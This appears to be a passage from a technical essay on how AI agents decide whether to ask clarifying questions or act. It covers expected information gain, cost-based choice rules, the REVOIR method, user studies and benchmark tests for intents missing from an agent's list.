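Adding the catch-all only partly fixes this. With five hypotheses at 0.2 each, the open-ended question and a list that includes "something else" both score 2.32 bits. The calculation treats all unlisted intents as a single outcome, so a bare "something else" counts for as much as a full description of what the user wants. If there were 16 equally likely unlisted intents, learning which one the user had would add 4 bits. One user in five has an unlisted intent, so the open-ended question should score 0.8 bits more than the list. The agent can't normally calculate this difference because it doesn't know what the unlisted intents are. A developer with records of intents that earlier lists missed could have the agent simulate users with those intents too.

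*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) measures a question's value without a list of candidates. A language model reads each answer, names the concepts it supports or contradicts, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance", and scores each one. A program turns the scores into probabilities and measures how much these change after each answer. This gives credit to an answer that introduces a new idea, but the change can be calculated only after the user answers, so the agent can't use it to choose its next question. The measure may also give new concepts too much credit, because its formula treats them as having had a probability of one in a trillion. Any new concept that enters at 0.3 therefore adds about 11 bits.

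### A rule for choosing

The agent can avoid these problems by comparing costs to the user instead of bits. For each option, the expected cost is:

expected cost = user's effort + chance of a wrong action × cost of a wrong action

The best option is the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the user has said "no" to both removing and moving files. If users answer wrongly 5% of the time, "something else" started with a probability of 0.2, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely under it, then renaming now has a probability of 0.70 and "something else" 0.19. Acting on the best guess, renaming, would therefore be wrong 30% of the time.

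The numbers in this example are invented. Answering "Is renaming the files what you meant?" takes the user 0.2 minutes, and answering an open-ended question takes 1 minute. One in ten users who want something else still says "yes" to renaming because it seems close enough. If the user says "no", the agent asks the open-ended question. The agent misreads one in fifty answers to the open-ended question.

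| Option | User's effort | Chance of a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Act, then accept corrections | 0 | 0.30 |
| Closed question, then an open one after a "no" | 0.47 minutes | 0.035 |
| Open-ended question at once | 1 minute | 0.02 |

The same probabilities can apply to deletion. A different user might say "yes" to removing files and "no" to removing old ones, which would put deleting duplicates at 0.70 and "something else" at 0.19. The best option then depends on what a mistake would cost, including the time to notice it, undo it and explain what the user really wanted:

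| Wrong action | Cost of the mistake | Act | Closed question | Open-ended question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename files, with a one-step undo | 1 minute | **0.30** | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Rename files, breaking links in other documents | 15 minutes | 4.50 | **1.00** | 1.30 |
| Delete files, with no backup | 120 minutes | 36.00 | 4.72 | **3.40** |
| Move "deleted" files to a holding folder | 3 minutes | 0.90 | **0.58** | 1.06 |

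Acting takes the least time overall when a mistake wastes less than about 1.8 minutes, and asking the open-ended question takes the least when a mistake wastes more than about 34 minutes. In between, the agent should ask the closed question. Acting is best when a mistake is easy to undo because a correction works like an answer to an open-ended question, but only users whose request the agent misread have to write one.

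The holding folder in the last row helps more than any of the questions, cutting the lowest expected time lost when removing files from 3.40 minutes to 0.58. Even after the user answers an open-ended question, permanent deletion has a 2% chance of causing a two-hour loss, so the agent should show the user which files it plans to delete.

The thresholds depend heavily on how many people accept a wrong suggestion. If half of the users who want something else say "yes" to the closed question, it takes the least time overall only when a mistake wastes between about 2.4 and 5 minutes. The survey experiments on missing answers suggest that developers shouldn't assume that few users will accept a wrong suggestion.

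The choice also depends on how much the agent doubts its list. After the user rejects renaming, the third "no", the probability of the catch-all rises to 0.41 and that of each listed interpretation falls to 0.15. Confirming one guess then never takes the least time on average. The agent should ask the open-ended question unless a mistake would waste less than about 1.2 minutes. A list with a free-text "something else" would be easier to answer, but users who settle for a listed answer make a wrong action more likely.

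### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent that makes this kind of comparison automatically. Their method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), gives each possible action a reward from 0 to 1 under each interpretation and averages the rewards by weight. It then compares two values:

1. **Asking.** The agent simulates one user for each interpretation, has each answer the question, updates its weights and estimates the reward of acting on the new weights. It subtracts the cost of the messages from the average.
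2. **Acting.** The agent estimates the reward of acting now. If users can correct it, it adds the reward of trying again after a simulated correction, minus the cost of writing that correction, multiplied by the chance that a correction will be needed.

Under REVOIR, the agent asks only if the first value is higher. A question that sharpens the agent's beliefs without changing what it would do has no value under this rule, though its EIG could still be high. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that EIG is the special case in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the user's intent.

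The cost of a message depends on a word budget that the user sets. It is 0 for a message within the budget and rises linearly to 1 at twice the budget. If the budget for the user's messages is 50 words, a 60-word answer has a cost of 0.2. An open-ended question that needs only a one-sentence reply would therefore add no cost.

They tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several possible meanings. A language model played the user, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the agent's first answer was final, while in the other the user could correct it. The table gives averages for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. REIGN is REVOIR with EIG in place of task reward, and ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model reasons in text and decides whether to ask a question.

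| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions + corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, smallest budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, largest budget | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 + 1.67 | 0.556 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |

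When corrections became possible, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. At the smallest budget, the corrections outnumbered the questions avoided, so users stepped in slightly more often in total (2.24 times instead of 1.94). At every larger budget, they stepped in less often. ReAct asked more questions when it could be corrected, although it needed fewer of them to be right.

The scores fall in a narrow range, from 0.495 for answering immediately to 0.619 for a model that already had the correct answer and only rephrased it. REVOIR's main benefit here is saving the user time.

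The second test, ADAPT, involved a simulated household robot that prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had no examples of, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. Users couldn't correct the robot in this test.

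REVOIR simulates only users whose intent is on its list of interpretations (five in the CondAmbigQA tests), so it would assign no extra value to an open-ended question that might reveal that the user wants a consistent layout. It also estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its leading interpretation. In the original conversation, renaming reached a weight of 0.86, so REVOIR would estimate a 14% chance of a correction, although this user would object to any renaming they noticed. A real reply can still add the layout to the list at the next turn, but REVOIR doesn't account for this when choosing a question.

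Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also made the simulated users brush off some questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's own user model did not account for. REVOIR still performed well, but the test changed only how users answered and left their intent unchanged.

### Whether users will make the correction

Acting first works only if people notice that something is wrong and say so. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user by having people read 89 finished conversations, play the part of the user, and judge whether the final answer was satisfactory. People agreed with the simulator in 72 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Several of those 10 looked fine but conflicted with the user's intended meaning. Real users may therefore correct an agent less often than simulated ones.

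Asking questions first can make this worse. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people faced everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two clarifying questions, each with two options. Every participant then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered, even though the error had nothing to do with their answer. Their general trust in the assistant was no different, so a developer who measured only trust would not have seen the effect.

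The errors were hard to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and one noticed a factual error. A user who finds renamed files will probably notice the mistake sooner than someone reading a long recommendation, but after two questions about files, the user might assume the agent had a good reason for the new names.

A developer can include this when estimating the time lost to a mistake. Suppose users notice four out of five wrong renamings at once and lose 1 minute on each, but find the rest only when links fail and lose 15 minutes on each. The average mistake then takes 3.8 minutes instead of 1. Acting would take an average of 1.14 minutes and the closed question 0.60, so the agent should ask, even though a renaming can be undone in one step.

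An agent can also ask too many questions. *CLARA* (2026), a system for answering plain-language questions about cancer genomics data, always asked when the choice of meaning would change the result, but it also interrupted users 13 times when the choice made no difference. A competing system based on machine learning interrupted needlessly far less often but missed one important case. CLARA's approach is clearly worthwhile if one silent error does more harm than 13 needless questions. That might be true for a folder of financial records, but it probably isn't for a folder of drafts.

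### Open-ended and closed questions compared

In simulations, open-ended questions do far better than yes/no questions. Hutson and colleagues had one language model identify everyday objects by questioning another, with up to 50 questions per object and no list of candidates. Llama-3.3 70B identified 32.1% of 858 objects when it could ask only yes/no questions. When it could ask anything, it identified 39.4%, but only 5.9% of its questions were open-ended. When the researchers required it to ask open-ended questions until it was ready to guess, it identified 97.4% and averaged 8 questions instead of 23.

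Much of the original model's trouble came from asking nearly identical questions in a row, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Forbidding consecutive questions of the same type raised its success rate to 80.0%. An agent that keeps asking about different operations on whole files has a similar problem.

These figures probably overstate the advantage of open-ended questions with real people, because a language model simulating a user answers every question fully and patiently. *ProCompNav* (2026) studied an agent that must find the particular object a user has in mind. All 20 participants preferred yes/no questions to open-ended ones and answered them faster, in a median of 2.69 seconds rather than 9.25. Of the open-ended answers in Korean, 89.1% contained three words or fewer, whereas simulated users wrote at length.

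Real users have still given useful information when an assistant asked for it. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a model asks a person questions in ordinary language to learn how they want a task done. They recruited 388 people and had GPT-4 question most of them for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, which email addresses a form should accept, or when stealing bread was ethical. Others described their preferences in a paragraph or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements on new cases.

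Yes/no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in all three areas, though the difference was uncertain for the ethical questions. Open-ended questions did especially well for articles. People generally found yes/no questions less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph. The results don't show that either kind of question is always better. GPT-4 could at least ask about each participant's preference based on the task description.

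Answers to open-ended questions can also be wrong. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, someone asked to describe a tidy folder could leave out a requirement they would recognise at once in an example.

More recent evidence suggests that an assistant can ask for longer answers without taking more of people's time. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from full descriptions of photographs and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. They rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered, so it could earn credit for details it would not have guessed.

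They then had 76 people describe a photograph for the assistant to reproduce. The participants could stop answering whenever they liked, and each of them used both the trained and the untrained model:

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between the description and the reference text | 0.018 | 0.035 |

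The trained model's questions were longer and drew longer answers, and an automated summary found fewer yes/no questions among them. The study did not directly compare open-ended questions with yes/no questions, so the improvement may come partly from asking about better subjects. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, whereas a user who wants a folder cleaned up has only an idea of the result, which makes an open-ended question harder to answer.

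### Wording an open-ended question

The strongest objection to open-ended questions is that they return the work to the user. Someone who typed "clean up the reports folder" was hoping not to plan the job, and a question like "Could you describe your requirements in more detail?" asks them to plan it. They may well reply "just make it tidy", which fits every interpretation.

*Asking What Matters: Reward-Driven Clarification for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a good question as one that asks for information that affects the result and that the user can realistically provide. The paper found that answerable questions build on evidence, ask for something specific, are narrow in scope and lead to an action. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these properties matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The study covered only software tasks and single rounds of questions.

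For the reports folder, the agent can look through the files first and then ask for something the user can point to or picture. Here are some untested suggestions, with replies that the user who wants consistent formatting might give:

| Question | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| "Is there one report that already looks the way you want?" | "The March one" |
| "What bothers you most when you use this folder?" | "Every report looks different" |
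| "What should be different when I've finished?" | "Same headings everywhere" |

The first question should be easy to answer in a few words. "The March one" is enough for the agent to compare that report with the others and discover that they have different headings and fonts. Someone who wanted duplicates deleted would probably say that the reports all look fine, which suggests that the problem isn't in their contents.

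The agent should avoid wording that carries over its assumptions. For example, "What should I do with the files?" suggests an operation on whole files, like the interpretations the user has already rejected. The agent should also ask one question at a time when a good answer takes thought, and let the user skip it. If the user answers "I'm not sure," the agent can infer that they haven't settled on a result, so more questions about their intent won't help much yet.

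Such a user may find it easier to react to an example. The agent can copy one report, rename the copy and show it beside the original, leaving the folder unchanged. This first attempt is easy to undo and gives the user something specific to reject. The user might reply, for instance, "The name's fine, but can you fix the layout?"

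## Testing whether an agent copes with a missing intent

A developer who has given an agent a catch-all, a "something else" option and an alarm for surprising answers needs to test whether they work. Researchers usually compare question-asking agents on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks, but a high score may not show what an agent does when the real intent is missing.

### How a benchmark can hide the fault

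Some benchmarks give the agent a complete list of possible answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests how well language models update their beliefs in an invented laboratory called ProteinWorld. The model is shown eight kinds of protein and chooses experiments to find out which one it has. Each kind takes a turn as the right answer, so the right answer is always on the list. In the simpler version, recent models that reason before answering calculated the probabilities almost exactly. But an agent can calculate correctly from a list that lacks the right answer, as the agent that renamed the reports did.

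Filbry and colleagues also used 20 Questions, with a list of animals that changes after every answer, so the target can be missing from it. One of their measures compares the model's probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives for the same list, so a model could score perfectly on it even if the list left out the target. The tasks in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) give every candidate in advance. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) scores questions against a fixed list, such as 116 animals for a game with 27 targets. A question that is useful only because it points to something off the list gets no credit.

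Other benchmarks make the simulated user too helpful. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oracle communication assumption" for the belief that users' messages always convey their intent accurately and in full. If the simulated user answers "Should any files be removed?" with "No, I want the formatting corrected," the agent learns the missing intent after one question, without having noticed that it was missing.

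Scoring only final success also hides the fault. Zhang and colleagues compare 16 earlier benchmarks for unclear or changing requests. Ten score only final success, and just two measure how much of the user's intent the agent recovered. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to ask clarifying questions resolved unclear requests better than its competitors, yet it settled every required point in only 35% of the tasks in one test set and 51% in another.

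### CondAmbigQA as an example

CondAmbigQA, the dataset behind REVOIR's question-answering results, is a useful case because it lists possible meanings for each question. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a condition as a set of contextual constraints that must hold for an answer to be correct. For example, the answer to "Who was the king of England in 1688?" is James II if the user means before the Glorious Revolution, and William III if they mean after it.

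Each entry contains a question, 20 passages from Wikipedia, and a list of conditions with their answers and citations. GPT-4o drafted the conditions from the passages and human annotators corrected them, which cut annotation time from 15–20 minutes per question to 5–7. The first version had 200 questions, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a later, larger version.

A tester can pick one condition as the user's hidden intent. But the conditions don't cover everything a person might mean, and the dataset's paper describes a complete list as infeasible. A language model drafted the conditions, so they may also favour meanings that language models readily generate. If so, an agent built on a similar model would miss fewer intents in this test than with real users.

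In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given the hidden condition and answers each question in one sentence, using only the condition and its background passages. If these don't contain an answer, it must reply, "That is irrelevant." A human user who wants the formatting corrected would probably just say "no" to a question about removing files. An agent that learned to take "That is irrelevant" as a sign that it had missed the intent could therefore do well in the test but badly with people.

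REVOIR generates its own interpretations, so the hidden condition may sometimes be missing from its list. However, the main scores combine those conversations with the others.

Grading final answers can also reward an agent that hasn't worked out what the user meant. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite named the actors from several versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, the model did better when it answered immediately than when it used any of the question-asking methods. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that these broad answers explain the result, because the grading doesn't penalise extra on-topic answers. An agent that has to change a folder can't cover several meanings this way.

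### Running each request twice

A tester needs conversations in which the intent is known to be missing. One way to get them is a removal test, which runs the same request with and without the intended interpretation:

1. Take a request with an annotated intent, and prepare a starting list that contains the intent and several plausible alternatives.
2. Run the conversation with the full list.
3. Remove the intended interpretation and its paraphrases, rescale the remaining weights to add up to one, and run the conversation again.
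4. Use the same simulated user in both runs, with the same hidden intent, instructions and settings. If the agent asks the same question in both, the user should give the same answer.
5. Record the weights, predictions, questions, answers and actions at every turn.

For the reports folder, the full list might contain the four original interpretations and "correct the formatting", each with a probability of 0.2. An agent that treats the user's answers as certain would find the right intent after three questions, because a "no" to removing, moving and renaming files leaves only the formatting. Without "correct the formatting" on the list, the same agent would give renaming a probability of 1 after two questions. A benchmark that rewarded confidence and fewer questions would score the second run higher, even though the agent reached the wrong intent.

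Finding the paraphrases takes care. "Give every report the same layout" should be removed, and so should "rename the files and fix the headings", because it contains the intent. As before, interpretations are grouped by what the agent would do, and a program can sometimes check whether two belong together. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses a dataset called Ambrosia, in which people ask for information from a database. "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" could apply the budget to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. Each meaning has its own database query, so a program can run both queries and compare the results.

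Ambrosia's ambiguous requests have only 2.3 interpretations on average, and the CondAmbigQA questions in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test set have 1.9. Removing the intended one often leaves a single interpretation, so the agent has nothing to ask about. The tester should therefore add plausible alternatives before the first run and check that none of them matches the user's intent.

The tester must also remove the real intent from every prompt that contains the list of hypotheses. Choudhury and colleagues sometimes show the model this list when it writes candidate questions, and they warn that this can tie the questions too closely to the listed hypotheses. If the intent stays in that prompt, the agent may ask about it even though it is missing from the list used for scoring.

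For agents that generate new interpretations, the second run needs two versions. In one, the tester removes the intent only from the starting list, so the model can still generate it later. In the other, the tester blocks the intent until the user mentions it, which shows whether the agent can recover when its model would never generate the intent.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
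|---|---|
| False convergence | Share of missing-intent runs in which a listed interpretation reaches the threshold for acting |
| Detection | Share of missing-intent runs in which the agent signals that its list is wrong |
| False alarms | Share of runs with the intent listed in which the agent gives the same signal |
| Questions until recovery | Number of questions before the real intent is on the list and has the highest probability |
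| Harm before recovery | Cost to the user of everything the agent changed before that point |

Runs in which the agent never recovers should stay in the results, counted as having used the maximum number of questions. Otherwise, an agent that recovers quickly in a few easy cases and never in the rest would look fast.

Here are invented results for 100 conversations, chosen from the runs so that 30 have a missing intent:

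| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent missing | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Intent listed | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The detection rate is 18/30, or 60%, and the false alarm rate is 7/70, or 10%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 18/25, or 72%. With so few conversations, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%.

Precision depends on how often intents are missing. With the same detection and false alarm rates, it would be 86% if half the conversations had a missing intent, but only 11% if one in fifty did. The developer should recalculate precision using the rate of missing intents among real users.

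Detection also doesn't measure whether the alarm came in time. Suppose the agent renamed the files before the alarm in 4 of the 18 detected cases, and renamed them in 9 of the 12 it missed. It then falsely converged in 13 of 30 conversations, or 43%, and warned the user in time in only 14.

The run with the full list helps to explain failures, because if the agent can't find the intent even when it is listed, the user model may be at fault. Kim and Jung (2026) made a similar check in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, where they removed the right options from multiple-choice questions. For their main comparison, they counted only questions that the model had always answered correctly when the right option was present.

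### The nearest published test

Topic searches of preprints from 2025 onwards turned up no example of this test on agents that choose clarifying questions, but one could still exist among the papers that cite the main methods. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark changes the user's request, for example by leaving out a requirement, but doesn't change the agent's list of interpretations.

The closest match comes from automated science. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that experiments on simulated physical systems and can add new mechanisms to its theory from a fixed library. For 200 systems, the researchers left the true mechanism out of the library. In 88% of them, the program correctly reported that the library was insufficient, and in 5.5% it settled on a false theory. A version that chose theories separately from experiments reported the problem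 in only 70%. When the starting theory was adequate, the program revised it unnecessarily in 1.9% of cases.

The program checks for a problem after every result, so it has to control false alarms. It divides the probability that an alternative gave to all the results by the highest probability that any version of the current theory gives them, and it rejects the current theory only if this ratio passes a fixed limit. For a 5% overall risk of rejecting a correct theory, the first limit is 40. The risk stays within 5% however often the program checks.

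For the reports folder with 5% slips, the same rule would raise the alarm at the sixth "no" if the alternative gave each "no" a probability of 0.8, but only at the twelfth if it gave "yes" and "no" equal chances. A strict limit on false alarms can therefore make detection too slow, so a tester should report both false alarms and detection speed.

### What language models do when no option is right

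Testers often use a language model as the simulated user, so its behaviour when no option fits affects the results. Most of the available evidence comes from models answering factual questions.

Older models were poor at noticing that the right option was missing. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) left the right option out of 150 questions. GPT-4o recognised that nothing fitted in 29% of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 7%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to review its answers, its rate rose to 40%, but its accuracy on questions that did have a right option fell from 89% to 17%.

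Kim and Jung tested newer models on mathematics questions. A wrong option cost a point and abstaining cost nothing. This table shows how often models still picked a wrong option on questions they had reliably answered before:

| Model | Told only about the penalty | Also told to abstain if no option was valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 45.5% |
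| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 9.1% |

With the fuller instruction, the rate was 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made almost no difference. On 340 questions from a wider range of subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time, and 42.2% of the time on those it had reliably answered before. However, the 340 questions also had fewer options.

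The plausibility of the remaining options seems to matter a great deal. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random wrong choices, but for only 7% to 37% of lists from the ECtHR dataset. A test that replaces the real intent with implausible alternatives would therefore be too easy. Low confidence isn't a reliable sign that the right option is missing either. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), models answering questions about videos were almost as confident after the researchers removed the right answer.

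A model playing a user has an advantage over these models because its intent is written in its prompt, so it only has to compare the options with that intent. But it may still pick an answer that doesn't fit in order to be cooperative, as people do in surveys. A tester can measure this by showing the simulated user questions in which no listed answer fits, with and without a "something else" option, and counting how often it picks one that doesn't fit.

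### How a compliant simulator conceals the failure

Suppose the simulated user wants the formatting corrected, which isn't among the agent's four interpretations, and picks "rename the files" instead. The agent expected one of those four answers, so it renames the files. If the tester then asks the simulated user whether the result is right, it may say yes because it chose that option, and the test will record a success even though the formatting hasn't been corrected.

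Even a low error rate adds up over a conversation. If the simulated user wrongly accepts a listed answer 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 27% chance of making at least one mistake in three questions.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by using a program with fixed rules to choose what the simulated user reveals. The language model only identifies which requirement the agent's question concerns and puts the program's choice into words. A tester can also check every reply against the hidden intent. In the invented example, suppose 6 of the 12 missed cases contain a reply that the intent doesn't support. Excluding those 6, the agent detected 18 of 24 missing intents, or 75%.

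But real users also settle for a listed answer, so 75% may be too optimistic. The tester should run the test with a faithful simulated user and again with one that settles at a fixed rate, such as 20% or 50%. The first run shows whether the agent can use a clear signal that the intent is missing, and the second shows how much it depends on getting that signal.

The simulated user shouldn't decide whether the agent succeeded. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulator with people and found that it accepted 7 of the 15 answers people rejected. When the task involves a folder, a program can instead compare the final files with the recorded intent.

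### Checks with people

People should first check that each hidden intent is something a person might mean by the request, and that no remaining interpretation amounts to the same thing.

Real people should then take the simulated user's place in some of the conversations. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' participants only read finished conversations. That can show whether people would accept the result, but not how they would have answered the agent's questions. In a live test, the developer can count how often people choose "something else", mention the missing intent without prompting, or accept a wrong result, and then adjust the simulated user to match. Several people should judge each result, since judgments can differ. When eight people in that study judged the same ten conversations, they were unanimous on six and split evenly on one.

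The last check should use people's own requests, because role-play gives them an intent that somebody else wrote. Before the agent asks anything, each person writes down what the finished folder should look like and keeps it from the agent. The developer then compares this description with the agent's first list of interpretations. This gives the real rate of missing intents, which the developer needs to calculate precision and to set the catch-all's starting probability. The agent should work on a copy of the folder, because in some of these conversations it will wrongly rename every report.
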